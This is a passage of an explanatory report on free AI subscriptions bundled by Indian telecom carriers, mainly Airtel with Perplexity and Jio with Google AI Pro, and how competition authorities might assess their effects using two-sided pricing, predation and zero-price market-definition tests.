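# Free AI subscriptions through telecom carriers and their effect on competition in frontier AI

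## What the deals are and what has to be judged

Since at least 2024, AI companies have been giving away paid subscriptions through telecom carriers. Under a carrier deal, the carrier's customers get an AI subscription free or at a discount for a fixed number of months (the free period), after which the normal price applies. The largest deals so far, by number of eligible customers, are in India. In July 2025, Bharti Airtel, the country's second-largest carrier, began offering all its customers a year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search service. In October 2025, Reliance Jio, the largest carrier, followed with eighteen months of Google AI Pro, a package centred on Gemini.

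Customers who accept these offers benefit immediately. The worry is that current and potential competitors will give up on the market, and that customers will face higher prices in a few years as a result.

### The products and the market

The customer receives an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, a consumer app or website that answers requests using a large AI model. The most capable models available at a given time are called frontier models, and few companies train them. A company can run an assistant without training a frontier model. Airtel's (2025) announcement of the Perplexity offer listed access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude among the benefits. Google AI Pro runs on Google's own models, and its subscribers get new ones quickly. Lokmat Times reported on 19 November 2025 that Jio was adding Gemini 3 to the free plan, a day after Google unveiled it.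 Airtel therefore distributed an assistant that competes with ChatGPT but depends on OpenAI for some of its models. Jio distributed a product that Google controls from the model to the app, so any effect on frontier AI, as opposed to assistants, is more direct in Jio's case.

Carriers have long practised bundling, the sale of several products as one package. Indian carriers included Netflix and Disney+ Hotstar in their plans before they offered AI, in a country where only about 18% of 547 million streaming viewers pay for a subscription, according to The Secretariat's *Airtel Is Giving Free Perplexity AI*. Tying is a narrower practice in which a firm supplies a product only to buyers who also take another, or gives those buyers better terms. Jio's offer somewhat resembles tying because the subscription is free only to customers on certain Jio plans.

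Competition authorities worry more about such practices where a few firms already hold most of the market. The usual measure of this concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Four firms with a quarter of the market each give an HHI of 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one of them grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the index rises to 5,200. A free product has no sales revenue from which to calculate shares, so an assessor has to choose something else to count.

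### What each party gives and gets

The AI company provides the subscription and the computing that free subscribers use, and in return gets access to people it would otherwise have to win one at a time. Perplexity needed that access in India, where it had 3.7 million monthly active users (people who open a service at least once in a month) between April and June 2025, against ChatGPT's 19.8 million, according to Sensor Tower figures in a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. In Bharti Airtel's *Conference Call Transcript* (2025), the carrier's managing director, Gopal Vittal, put take-up at over 5 million three weeks after the launch, though people can claim a subscription without using it.

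Google's need for a carrier deal is less obvious. It already reached Indians through Android, Search and YouTube, and was giving Indian students a free year of its AI plan, according to Business Reporter's *Google to offer free Gemini AI access*. Jio gave it a way to reach customers of every age and occupation, and an app where they could activate the plan.

For its part the carrier supplies the shop window. Airtel customers claim their offer in the Airtel Thanks app and Jio customers in MyJio, and Airtel also sent its customers text messages about it. In return a carrier hopes for customers who pay more or stay longer. Martusewicz-Kulinska and Rebbeck (2025), in *Telecoms operators are hoping to defend ASPU by bundling in AI products*, argued that unlimited data contracts have undone the older method, which was to charge more for more data, and that operators need new services in their plans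 to justify higher prices. (ASPU is average spend per user.)

Jio's terms fit that account. Jio Platforms, which owns the carrier, reported average revenue of ₹214 per customer per month for the quarter to March 2026, and the free subscription required a plan of ₹349 or more. It also reported that 1.67% of customers left each month, or nearly nine million of its 524.4 million. An eighteen-month benefit that depends on staying with the plan should lower that rate. The rate was higher a year earlier, at 1.81%, but it was only 1.52% in March 2024, when there was no Google offer, so these figures don't show whether the offer helped Jio keep customers.

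The customer pays nothing extra for the subscription but still gives something up. A Jio customer has to keep a qualifying plan. Perplexity uses its users' questions and answers to improve its models unless they turn this sharing off, and Mohit Chawdhry, a technology policy specialist, told The Secretariat that the average user probably would not. Users may also see advertisements. *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (Gupta, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would show them to Indian users of its free service and of ChatGPT Go, its low-priced subscription, and that it had promised to keep users' chats and personal details from advertisers.

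### The Indian offers side by side

OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year to users in India from 4 November 2025, five days after Jio's launch. It offered the subscription directly, without a carrier, so comparing it with carrier deals in India during the same months can help an assessor judge what a carrier adds to a giveaway.

| Offer | Start | Free period | Who qualifies | List value | Closed to new users | Price afterwards |
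|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airtel and Perplexity Pro | 17 July 2025 | 12 months | All Airtel customers (mobile, Wi-Fi, satellite TV), about 360 million | ₹17,000 | January 2026 | $17 a month or $167 a year (about ₹15,000) |
| Jio and Google AI Pro | 30 October 2025 for ages 18 to 25; all ages from November 2025 | 18 months | Customers on unlimited 5G plans of ₹349 or more | ₹35,100 | November 2026 (reported) | ₹1,950 a month |
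| ChatGPT Go, direct from OpenAI | 4 November 2025 | 12 months | Users in India | ₹4,788 (12 × ₹399) | Not known | ₹399 a month |

Reliance and Google described the Jio offer differently on the day they announced it. Reliance Industries, Jio's parent, promised in *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution* (2025) to extend it to "every Jio customer nationwide". In *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, the Google vice presidents Woodward and Ben-Yair (2025) offered it to "every eligible Jio user" and limited it to unlimited 5G plans. Google's wording was accurate. Jio dropped the age limit within three weeks but kept the 5G condition. Jio's factsheet (2026) lists a little over 268 million 5G customers, about half its base, which is the most that could qualify.

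The offer closed to new users after about a year. Chouhan (2026), in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*, reported on 16 November that people who had already activated it would keep their eighteen months as long as they stayed on a qualifying plan, and that Jio was now offering a subscription to Canva, a design tool, instead. This suggests that Jio sees AI as one of several perks to rotate, as it once rotated streaming services.

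Airtel's launch announcement for its free Perplexity subscription did not mention a payment card. Padmanabhan (2026) reported in *From 'free for a year' to card-on-file* that by January 2026, Perplexity was asking Airtel customers in the middle of their free year to enter one, and that its email said the subscription would renew automatically unless they cancelled. Airtel said that it had not changed the commercial terms and that no customer would be charged by default. For customers who entered a card, the two companies' statements seem to conflict. The episode also shows that the carrier advertises the offer while the AI company controls the account and billing.

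The Airtel deal is also exclusive. Airtel confirmed to TechCrunch that no other Indian carrier may offer Perplexity to its subscribers. The restriction binds Perplexity but leaves Airtel free to deal with Perplexity's rivals. Airtel already had a partnership with Google, announced in May 2025, that gave its postpaid and Wi-Fi customers six months of free cloud storage. Vittal was still promoting it to analysts in August. When Reliance and Google announced their partnership, neither ruled out similar Google deals with other carriers.

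The free periods end at very different times. The earliest Airtel subscriptions ended in July 2026. The first ChatGPT Go subscriptions followed on 4 November 2026, when anyone who had not cancelled would be charged ₹399, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Jio's first subscribers have until the end of April 2027, and those who joined just before the offer closed have until about May 2028. Evidence on how many people stay and pay will therefore come last for Google.

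Subscribers also do not always pay the list price after the free period ends. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) described a discount to ₹99 a month that OpenAI was showing to some subscribers who tried to cancel, apparently after they gave price as the reason and Gemini as the alternative.

The list values overstate what most customers saved, because few of the people who claimed these subscriptions would have bought them. Jio's ₹35,100 is eighteen times the ₹1,950 monthly price that TelecomTalk's *Jio AI Offer with Google Now Live for Everyone* gives for Google AI Pro. That monthly price is about nine times what Jio earns from an average customer. Perplexity Pro costs roughly ₹1,400 a month, while Airtel was earning ₹250 a month per mobile customer when the deal began. The list values are also a poor guide to what the subscriptions cost to provide.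 Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* cited industry estimates that a Pro user might cost Perplexity as little as $2, against a retail price of $200.

### Deals outside India

Perplexity had agreements with more than 25 carriers around the world by July 2025, so the Airtel deal was a large example of a strategy it was already using. SoftBank in Japan began giving its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro in June 2024, and SK Telecom in South Korea followed later that year. Deutsche Telekom in Germany offered a free Pro subscription and was also working on an "AI phone" with Perplexity built in.

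The difference between a voucher and a built-in assistant matters to an assessor because both can be free to the customer yet leave rivals in quite different positions. An Indian customer has to open the carrier's app and claim the offer, and someone who does nothing gets no new assistant. An assistant that comes with the phone reaches people who never chose it, and a rival then has to persuade them to look for another.

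India's deals also differ in their scale and partners. Airtel made its offer to all of its roughly 360 million customers, mobile and otherwise. Jio's partner, Google, is also one of its owners. Google held 7.73% of Jio Platforms before Jio's share sale, and an affiliate of Meta, which has a competing AI assistant, held 9.98%, according to the official summary of the draft prospectus, dated 19 June 2026. As shareholders, Google and Meta both gain a little from anything that makes Jio's customers stay longer or pay more.

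### What the companies have disclosed about money

No payment between the parties is public for either Indian deal. Airtel disclosed none in its announcement, in the version that Bharti Airtel (2025) filed with the stock exchange, or in Vittal's prepared remarks to analysts, in which he cited Perplexity as an example of using partners to give customers an advantage. Airtel later said that the "commercial terms" had not changed, which confirms that such terms exist.

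Jio might have had to disclose more because its owner went through a share sale in 2026. VCCircle's *Mukesh Ambani's Jio files updated prospectus for record India IPO* (2026) dates the updated prospectus to 14 October. The June summary lists access to AI assistants among the things Jio Platforms offers consumers, but gives no figure for the arrangement with Google. One reason may be that Google's partner is Reliance Intelligence, a subsidiary of Reliance Industries, which also owns 66.43% of Jio Platforms. If any money changed hands, it may appear only in Reliance Intelligence's accounts and not in the carrier's.

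Outlook Business' *Reliance Ties Up with Google to Offer Gemini Pro Plan Free* described the offer as coming "without any additional cost to Jio". Read literally, this would mean that Google pays the whole cost. But the phrase could as easily be a slip for "Jio users", which is how Google put it, so it isn't reliable evidence of who pays.

Payment may also have come through other agreements. The same Reliance announcement included one to widen access in India to Google's AI chips through Google Cloud and another that made Reliance Intelligence a partner in selling Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. A company can recover the cost of free subscriptions through such agreements, so looking at the consumer offer alone could mislead in either direction.

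Who pays whom determines what kind of case this is. If the carrier buys subscriptions wholesale and gives them to its customers, the AI company is selling at a positive price and the carrier is paying for a promotion. If the AI company pays the carrier, it is buying distribution, and the concern shifts to whether rivals can buy the same. If neither pays, they are bartering. An authority with the power to demand the contracts could quickly find out which applies, but outsiders have to infer it from the public terms.

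### What an assessor has to decide

Two Indian bodies could take up the matter. The Competition Commission of India (CCI) enforces competition law, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) regulates carriers and their tariffs. Except for the seventh, the questions below are ordered so that later answers depend on earlier ones. The seventh concerns an ex ante rule, which forbids a practice in advance without requiring proof of harm in each case. Breaking such a rule would count against a deal regardless of the answers to the first six questions.

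1. Why is the subscription free? Companies give things away to win customers, to sell advertising, to collect data or to hurt a competitor, and the later tests read differently depending on which of these is at work.
2. Which market does the deal affect, and how concentrated is it? The candidates include AI assistants, frontier models and mobile connections, and a firm that is small in one can be dominant in another.
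3. Is this predatory pricing, that is, selling below cost to drive out or weaken rivals, with a view to higher prices later? The answer turns on what a free subscriber costs to serve and on the prospect of recoupment, the earning back of the losses.
4. Does the bundling or the exclusivity cause foreclosure, denying rivals the customers or distribution they need to compete? A free offer can do this even when the price is not predatory.
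5. Do users stay when the free period ends, and if so, why? They may like the product, or they may face a switching cost, which is what a user loses in money, time or stored material by moving to a rival. Many may be multi-homing, using several assistants at once, in which case a free subscription to one takes less from the others.
6. Do the extra users supply data that improves the product in a way that rivals cannot match, and does the advantage last?
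7. Does India's 2016 ban on content-based data pricing reach the deals? TRAI aimed it at practices such as zero-rating, in which a carrier does not charge for the data that a chosen app consumes, and a free subscription is not obviously the same thing.
8. If a deal does harm competition, what should a regulator do about it, given that millions of people are part-way through a free period that the companies promised them?

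## Working out why the subscription is free

A subscription may be free for several ordinary reasons. Someone else may be paying, such as an advertiser or the carrier. The seller may be spending money now on customers who will pay later, or may know that people respond to "free" more strongly than to any low price. The explanation that raises competition concerns is that the seller expects to profit only if the offer weakens its rivals or drives them out. Customers can't tell which explanation applies from the offer alone, so an assessor needs to find out who pays the company, when they pay, and whether the offer would be worth making if every rival stayed in the market.

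### Prices when another group pays

A newspaper sells copies to readers and space to advertisers, and it can charge advertisers more if it has more readers. Economists call this a two-sided market, where a firm serves two groups and each group's presence is worth something to the other. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Rochet and Tirole (2003) worked out how such a firm should divide its charges between the two groups, with payment cards as a leading example. Suppose a card payment costs the network ₹2 to process and the shop pays ₹3. The network earns ₹1 even if the cardholder pays nothing, so it gains from every extra payment and may reward cardholders for using their cards more. In Rochet and Tirole's model of a single platform, profit is highest when adding a rupee to the fee on either side would lose the same percentage of payments.

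Armstrong (2006), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, gave a formula for two competing platforms. Call the users group 1 and the advertisers group 2. Everyone in each group chooses one platform, and in equilibrium the platforms split both groups equally. Each platform then charges its users

p1 = f1 + t1 − α2

- p1 is the price to each user.
- f1 is the cost of serving one user.
- t1 is the margin from differentiation. It is large when users strongly prefer one platform for reasons other than price, and small when the platforms are much alike.
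- α2 is what the other side, here the advertisers, gains from each extra user. (Armstrong sets the size of each group to one, so α2 is an amount per user, like the other terms.)

Without advertisers, the price would be f1 + t1, the cost plus a margin. Advertising lowers it by α2. When one user moves from platform B to platform A, A's advertisers can reach one more person and B's can reach one fewer, so A's lead over B for any advertiser grows by 2α2. A can raise its advertising price by that much without losing an advertiser. Since A serves half of the advertisers, the user brings in α2. Competition for users makes the platforms pass all of this on as a lower price.

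With invented values of f1 = 60, t1 = 40 and α2 = 120 rupees per month, the formula gives 60 + 40 − 120 = −20, so each platform would want to pay its users ₹20 a month. Companies rarely do this, because people would open accounts for the money and never use the product. The price therefore stops at zero, and advertisers cover the ₹60 a month that each user costs the platform. Because the platform cannot profitably pay users the ₹20 in cash, it has a reason to give them something else of value, such as through tying.

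With the same numbers, a price below cost can be quite ordinary. The price falls below cost as soon as α2 exceeds t1, which is 40 here, but reaches zero only when α2 is at least f1 + t1, which is 100. With an α2 of 70, users would pay ₹30 for a service that costs ₹60 to provide, and this could continue indefinitely. The economist David Evans wrote in a comment for the US government's hearings on single-firm conduct that many platforms charge one side less than marginal cost, and that antitrust analysis should take account of it.

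In this model, competition between platforms cannot by itself push the price below cost. If the two products were identical, t1 would be zero, and without advertisers the price would settle at the cost f1, which is ₹60. A lower price would require either a second group that pays or some reason for a platform to lose money for a while.

The formula holds only if the platforms are different enough that neither can profitably take the whole market. In Armstrong's notation, 4 × t1 × t2 must exceed (α1 + α2)², where t2 is the differentiation margin on the advertisers' side and α1 is what a user gains from each advertiser. If users neither like nor dislike the advertisements, α1 is zero and the formula applies to the example only when t2 is above 90.

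A more important limit for AI assistants is that the model assumes each user chooses a single platform. Advertisers can reach someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini through either one, so each company gains less by winning that person and has less reason to charge nothing. Advertisers usually buy space on several platforms, a case Armstrong also covered. If users still choose only one platform, advertisers can reach them only there, so each platform can charge advertisers a lot and compete hard on the price to users.

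### Which assistants have advertisers

In India, advertising inside AI assistants is a few months old. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT there in the last week of August 2026. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Ads in India* (exchange4media, 2026) reports that they appear below the answers, labelled as sponsored, and that Pro and business subscribers do not see them. OpenAI's help centre had listed a minimum daily spend of ₹725 for Indian campaigns more than a week before the launch, according to Rijo's *OpenAI gains 32 ChatGPT ad markets in 5 days* (2026).

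Google already shows advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. In October 2026 it announced that it was extending them to ten more countries, including India, according to Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. The Gemini app, the main part of the Jio offer, has no advertisements yet. But Google DeepMind is recruiting an engineering director to build them, and Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, described a system that would use several messages in a chat to work out what a person might buy. The advertisements would have a large audience from the start, since the app now has more than a billion monthly users worldwide, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

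Perplexity comes closest to an assistant funded only by subscriptions. It began testing advertisements in the United States in November 2024, but subscriptions were its main source of income when it signed with Airtel.

Two-sided pricing does not explain the Indian giveaways well, at least at first. When Jio and OpenAI launched their offers in autumn 2025, neither ChatGPT nor the Gemini app carried advertisements anywhere. The companies may have planned to bring in advertisers, but advertisers were not yet paying for the free subscriptions.

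Advertising revenue per user is also still small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year and weekly users at more than 1 billion. That is under a dollar per user per year, or about ₹90, against ₹4,788 for a year of ChatGPT Go. The average understates revenue from each user who saw advertisements, because not everyone did, and the revenue was growing quickly. Even so, OpenAI charges Go subscribers ₹399 a month while also showing them advertisements, so it evidently does not expect advertisers to cover the plan's whole price.

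The most useful clue is the end date. A product funded by advertisers can stay free for as long as they keep paying, as Google Search has. All three Indian offers lasted a fixed twelve or eighteen months, after which the list price applied. The basic version that people fall back on if they don't renew might stay free. A lapsed Go subscriber still sees advertisements in the free service, so OpenAI earns something from the giveaway even if that person never pays.

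Google may also be giving Gemini away to protect its search business, though this is a guess about its motive. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and it can't show those ads to someone who asks ChatGPT instead of searching. A free year and a half of Gemini might be worth the cost if it keeps people's questions within Google, even if the app itself earns nothing. Protecting an existing business by offering a better product is ordinary competition, but a competition authority would want to know if Google subsidised Gemini mainly to stop rivals from growing into a threat to search.

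### The free period as an investment

A company without advertisers gets its money back only from users who later pay. The free period is an investment in a customer base, much like a newspaper's trial subscription. It makes sense for AI assistants because people can hardly judge one until they have used it for their own work. Large user numbers can also help a start-up such as Perplexity raise money from investors.

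Suppose 100 Airtel customers activate Perplexity Pro and each costs $2 to serve for the year, the lowest industry estimate. Perplexity spends $200. If customers who renew pay $167 for the next year and again cost $2 each to serve, two renewals cover the free year. At $20 per customer, Perplexity spends $2,000 and needs fourteen renewals. Two renewals per hundred customers looks easy, but fourteen looks ambitious because so few Indian streaming viewers pay for a subscription.

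In this calculation, the free subscription is an ordinary investment because the return doesn't depend on a rival leaving the market. This suggests that an authority should ask for the forecasts the company made before the launch, including the share of users it expected to keep and the price it expected to charge them. A forecast of modest renewals at the current list price, with ChatGPT and Gemini still available, would point to an innocent motive. A plan that broke even only at a much higher price, or with a share of users that no company could keep against those rivals, would look far more suspicious.

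The companies' behaviour since then fits the investment account reasonably well. Perplexity's mid-year request for a payment card makes sense if it was preparing to turn Airtel customers into paying subscribers. OpenAI's discount for people who tried to cancel Go suggests that it would rather keep a customer at a quarter of the price than lose one. Neither step shows whether customers will stay because they like the product. Firms in two-period models of switching costs also start with a low price and raise it once customers find it hard to leave, so a free start is equally consistent with lock-in.

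### Why a carrier takes part

A carrier can use a free AI subscription to move customers to more expensive plans or to keep them longer. In India, Jio required a plan of at least ₹349, which could push people to upgrade. Airtel set no minimum, so its offer could help it keep or attract customers but gave them no reason to upgrade.

Jio could gain a lot from upgrades. A customer who moved from the average of ₹214 a month to the ₹349 plan would pay up to ₹135 more a month, or ₹2,430 over eighteen months. The real gain is smaller because plan prices include tax and reported revenue does not. Also, many of those who claimed the offer must already have been on a qualifying plan, and they brought in no extra revenue.

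Jio's published figures improved. Average monthly revenue per customer rose from ₹206.2 in the quarter to March 2025 to ₹214 a year later, and the monthly departure rate fell over the same year by the equivalent of roughly 730,000 fewer departures a month. But these figures are averages across all customers, about half of whom could not claim the offer, and they would have improved anyway as people switched to 5G plans and home broadband.

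An analyst with Jio's own records could give a much better answer. Until Jio dropped the age limit, 25-year-olds could claim the offer and 26-year-olds, who are otherwise very similar, could not. If more 25-year-olds than 26-year-olds moved up to ₹349 plans in those first weeks, the offer probably caused the difference. That period is too short to show much about whether the offer stopped customers from leaving. To study that, the analyst could compare how many customers left plans just above and just below the ₹349 threshold, before and after the launch. The results would need some caution, because people who choose more expensive plans may be less likely to leave anyway.

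Any effect on customer retention at Airtel was probably small at first, because only about 1.4% of eligible customers had claimed the subscription after three weeks.

None of these motives requires an AI company to fail. A carrier does best when several AI companies compete to supply its perks, and Jio's replacement of Google AI Pro with Canva is consistent with that. Even Airtel's exclusivity has an ordinary reason, since Perplexity Pro would not keep customers at Airtel if Jio gave it away too. Jio's position is slightly more complicated because its parent group resells Google's business AI products, so it gains something when Gemini does well.

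Even if the carrier has no anticompetitive motive, the AI company could still have one. The carrier's motives explain why it would promote a free subscription, and perhaps why it would pay for one, but not why an AI company would supply millions of subscriptions for free, if that is what happened.

### What changes at exactly zero

The companies could have charged ₹49 a month, or ₹1. In *Zero as a Special Price*, Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely (2007) tested whether cutting a price to zero affects people differently from other price cuts. At a stand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they offered passers-by one chocolate each, either a cheap Hershey's Kiss or a Lindt truffle, which most people consider better. Nearly 400 people took part. Some saw the Kiss at 1 cent and the truffle at 15 cents. Others saw both prices cut by a cent, making the Kiss free and the truffle 14 cents.

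| | Kiss 1 cent, truffle 15 cents | Kiss free, truffle 14 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Kiss | 14% | 42% |
| Chose the truffle | 36% | 19% |
| Chose neither | 50% | 39% |

The truffle cost 14 cents more than the Kiss in both cases, so anyone who thought it worth the difference at the first pair of prices should have thought so at the second. The lower price might also have drawn in a few more buyers. Instead, the truffle's share almost halved. Not wanting to look for a coin could explain some of this, so the researchers repeated the test in a cafeteria, where the cashier added the price to a bill that people were paying anyway. People shifted to the free chocolate there too.

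In the experiment, the free chocolate took customers from a better one whose price had also fallen. If people choose assistants in the same way, a rival charging a small sum for a slightly better product loses more customers to a free one than the difference in price would suggest. But people eat a chocolate in a moment, whereas they use or ignore an assistant for months, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about who keeps using a subscription than about who claims one.

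Free offers also put some people off. *The Zero Price Effect(s)* noted that many participants in such studies turn down the free option, and found that a zero price raises demand but makes the offer seem less trustworthy. Perplexity's request for card details would reinforce any suspicion of a catch. It also brings back the small inconvenience that the cafeteria test removed.

### The case that the offers widen access

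The best argument for these deals is that few of the people who claimed a subscription would have bought one. Even ChatGPT Go, the cheapest of the three, costs nearly twice what Jio earns from an average customer. Someone who values Google AI Pro at ₹200 a month would not buy it at the list price. The Jio offer gives them eighteen months of it, worth ₹3,600 to them, and as long as serving them costs less than that, the deal creates value that a paid subscription would not have. It also takes no subscription revenue from rivals, because this person would not have paid them either.

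That argument is strong for students and small traders who need the longer documents, better models or storage that come with a paid plan, but weaker for access to AI in general. Anyone with a phone can already use the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and OpenAI says advertising helps pay for its free version. The carrier deals add premium features. Jio's terms also exclude the customers with the least money. The case that Airtel's offer widened access is stronger because it was open to every customer, but the offer lasted only a year per person.

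The weight the access argument deserves depends on what people were already using. Before Airtel's launch, ChatGPT had over five times as many monthly users in India as Perplexity. If most people who activated Perplexity Pro had never used an assistant, the deal brought new users into the market and took few from competitors. If most were already regular ChatGPT users, they still benefited from a free second assistant, but OpenAI had to compete again for users it already had.

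## Defining the market and measuring concentration when the price is zero

Perplexity can only have taken customers from ChatGPT if the two compete, and a competition authority decides that by defining a market. Roughly, a market is the smallest group of products whose sellers could make customers worse off if they acted as one company. Market shares depend heavily on which products the authority includes. ChatGPT has a large share of AI assistants in India but a much smaller share of all the ways to look something up on a phone, because those include Google Search.

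### The usual test

Authorities usually define a market by imagining that one company controls a group of products and makes a lasting price increase of 5 to 10%. If the increase would be profitable, those products form a market. If too many customers would leave for it to be profitable, the authority adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test. Economists call this the SSNIP test, for "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price".

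Suppose every paid assistant costs ₹400 a month and takes ₹240 to serve. A hypothetical monopolist of paid assistants earns ₹160 per subscriber, or ₹180 after a 5% price rise. The rise is profitable only if fewer than one subscriber in nine leaves (20 ÷ 180, or 11%). If 5% would go back to free assistants or a search engine, paid assistants are a separate market, but if 30% would, the market is wider.

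The test of a 5% price increase doesn't work when the price is zero, because 5% of zero is zero. An authority might instead consider whether users would stay if charged a small fee, such as ₹20 a month. *Antitrust in Zero-Price Markets* (Newman, 2016) describes an American court that reasoned this way in a case about Streamcast, a distributor of file-sharing software. The court rejected the proposed market because there was no indication that users would stay if charged even a nominal fee.

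Newman found two mistakes in that reasoning. No fee is small in proportion to zero, so any choice of fee is arbitrary. People also react so strongly to losing a free product that they may move to a poor substitute. If all assistants began charging ₹20, many Indians would probably return to ordinary web searches, but that would not show that web search limits what assistant providers can do to their users today.

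In *KinderStart v. Google* (2007), another American court concluded that there was no market because nobody pays Google to search. Gal and Rubinfeld called this a mistake in *The Hidden Costs of Free Goods* (2015), since users still decide how much to consume and companies still decide how much to supply.

The CCI has already defined a market for a free service, in its November 2024 order fining Meta over WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy. Wolters Kluwer's *Analysing CCI's Order on WhatsApp's 2021 Privacy Policy* explains that the CCI defined the market as messaging apps on smartphones in India and found Meta dominant in it, partly from WhatsApp's daily and monthly user numbers. According to the law firm ELP (2024), the order recognised that free services compete on privacy. LexisNexis reported that an appeal tribunal later rejected the finding that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to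 gain ground in advertising, because WhatsApp and Meta are distinct legal entities. That reasoning could matter for Jio, because Google's partner in the deal is a different Reliance company from the carrier.

### Testing with quality, attention and data

Gal and Rubinfeld suggested defining markets for free products by testing the effect of a small but lasting fall in quality instead of a price rise. China's Supreme People's Court took the same approach in *Qihoo 360 v. Tencent*, a case about free instant messaging.

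For AI assistants, the authority would imagine one company running all the free assistants in India and sending more questions to a cheaper, weaker model. Suppose the company earns ₹100 a month per user from advertisers and spends ₹60 on computing. If the switch cuts the computing cost to ₹54, the margin per user rises from ₹40 to ₹46, and the company profits from the switch as long as fewer than 13% of users leave (6 ÷ 46).

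An assistant company could supply evidence by giving a random 1% of its users the weaker model for a month and recording how many stopped using the app. The authority would then need to know where they went, because only people who stop using assistants altogether count towards the 13%. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini doesn't count, since the hypothetical monopolist would own both.

Newman warned that this test can miss market power where lower quality saves little money. A music service, for example, spends almost as much to stream poor sound as good sound, so even a monopolist would have little reason to lower the quality. This objection is weaker for AI assistants because larger models use more computing for every answer. A harder problem is deciding what counts as a 5% fall in quality when one user wants accurate code and another wants fluent Hindi. In *Quality considerations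 in digital zero-price markets* (2018), the OECD described the test as often mentioned but rarely applied, and expected authorities to use it mainly as a guide to qualitative judgement.

Newman proposed a second substitute, a small rise in what users give up instead of money, usually attention or personal information. With the same invented numbers, 5% more advertising might raise revenue from ₹100 to ₹105 per user, and the monopolist would gain if fewer than 11% left. But the Gemini app shows no advertising, so a 5% increase is still zero, just as with a zero price. ChatGPT has shown advertisements in India since August 2026, so an authority could at least study how many free users left after the launch, and whether they moved to Gemini or stopped using assistants.

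Data is harder to use. An assistant company could keep conversations for longer, or remove the setting that lets people refuse to share them for training. But many users would not notice, so their staying would be weak evidence about the alternatives. The company might also use the data to improve its models, in which case users would be giving up more data but getting a better product. Newman proposed asking whether a monopolist would take the extra data without improving the product, but this is difficult to observe when companies improve their assistants every few months. Data also does not have the same value to both sides, as the OECD pointed out. A rupee is worth the same to the user and the company, but a conversation may be worth far more to one than to the other.

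### Temporary offers and paid plans

The Indian deals are easier to analyse than a search engine in one respect, because the subscriptions have a price when the free period ends. The OECD suggested using the price over the customer's whole relationship with the company when the free offer is a trial. A Jio customer who takes eighteen free months and then pays ₹1,950 a month for another eighteen would spend ₹35,100 over three years, or ₹975 a month on average. A 5% rise in that average would be about ₹49, so the standard price-rise test works. But this calculation describes only people who are likely to renew, because the lifetime price is zero for everyone else.

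An authority that looks at behaviour during the free period could easily overestimate market power. A Gemini subscriber on Jio has little reason to respond if OpenAI cuts the price of ChatGPT Go by ₹100. The lack of switching might suggest that Google has no close competitors, when it is only a result of the subscription being free for now. Newman called this the reverse Cellophane fallacy. The original fallacy is named after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court saw customers switching between cellophane and other wrappings and concluded that cellophane's maker had no monopoly. But customers also switch when a monopolist has already raised its price as far as it can.

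Free and paid versions of a similar product may also belong to separate markets. Gal and Rubinfeld expected a price test to separate them in most cases, even where they do much the same job. People for whom the free version is good enough have usually chosen it already, so raising the paid price further makes few others switch. On that view, the free version of ChatGPT is in one market and Google AI Pro, at ₹1,950, is in another. A carrier deal lets a paid product compete in both, drawing people from the free versions as well as people who would have paid for a rival plan. ChatGPT Go, at ₹399, was probably the paid plan most exposed to Jio's offer until OpenAI made it free too.

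### The case for ordinary tools

Some economists and lawyers think that free products need little special treatment. In *Zero-Price Platform Services*, Raskovich and Yun (2022) disputed the idea that users must be paying in some hidden way. When a friend buys you lunch, you need not have paid for any of it, and a company can gain from its users' data without their losing anything of equal value. They also argued that a zero price is not in itself evidence of market power or its absence, since strong competition for users can push their price to zero, as in the two-sided pricing models.

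Delrahim (2019) gave the speech *I'm Free* as head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. He rejected an exemption for free products but saw no need to rewrite the law, because it already protected quality, choice and innovation. He advised authorities to examine a free product together with whatever earns the money. Evans (2011) gave the same advice, and the OECD quotes him as writing that "Zero is just another number".

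Gans (2019), in *The Specialness of Zero*, disagreed with that last point. In his model, companies have a reason to stop at zero, because paying users would attract people who had no use for the product. Edelman and Geradin (2018) noted on the Oxford Law Blogs that a price of zero makes it harder for new companies to compete, because they normally win customers by charging less and cannot easily charge less than nothing.

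In 2012 a Paris court found Google dominant in online mapping after most customers of Bottin Cartographes, which sold a paid mapping service, had moved to the free Google Maps. Gal and Rubinfeld thought the court should have looked at the product that earned the money, advertising linked to geographic searches, where Google might have faced more competition. For Gemini, that product could be later paid subscriptions or Google's search advertising, so the choice of market depends on why Google gives the subscription away.

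The case for using ordinary tools is fairly strong for the carrier deals, because the subscriptions have a list price and a date on which it takes effect. The case is weaker for the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which never have a price. For those, an authority would need some evidence about quality, even if that evidence came from internal experiments and surveys and did not allow an exact 5% test.

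### Frontier models, assistants and answer engines

The CCI published a study of the AI industry in October 2025, a few weeks before Jio's offer began. According to the law firm TT&A's *AI market study* (2025), it divides the industry into upstream layers (data, computing and foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many uses) and downstream layers, where companies adapt the models and offer them to users. Few Indian companies work upstream. ProMarket reports that the study found only 3% working on foundation models, compared with 20% in the data layer. Any Indian rivals that the carrier deals harm are therefore more likely to be building applications than training frontier models.

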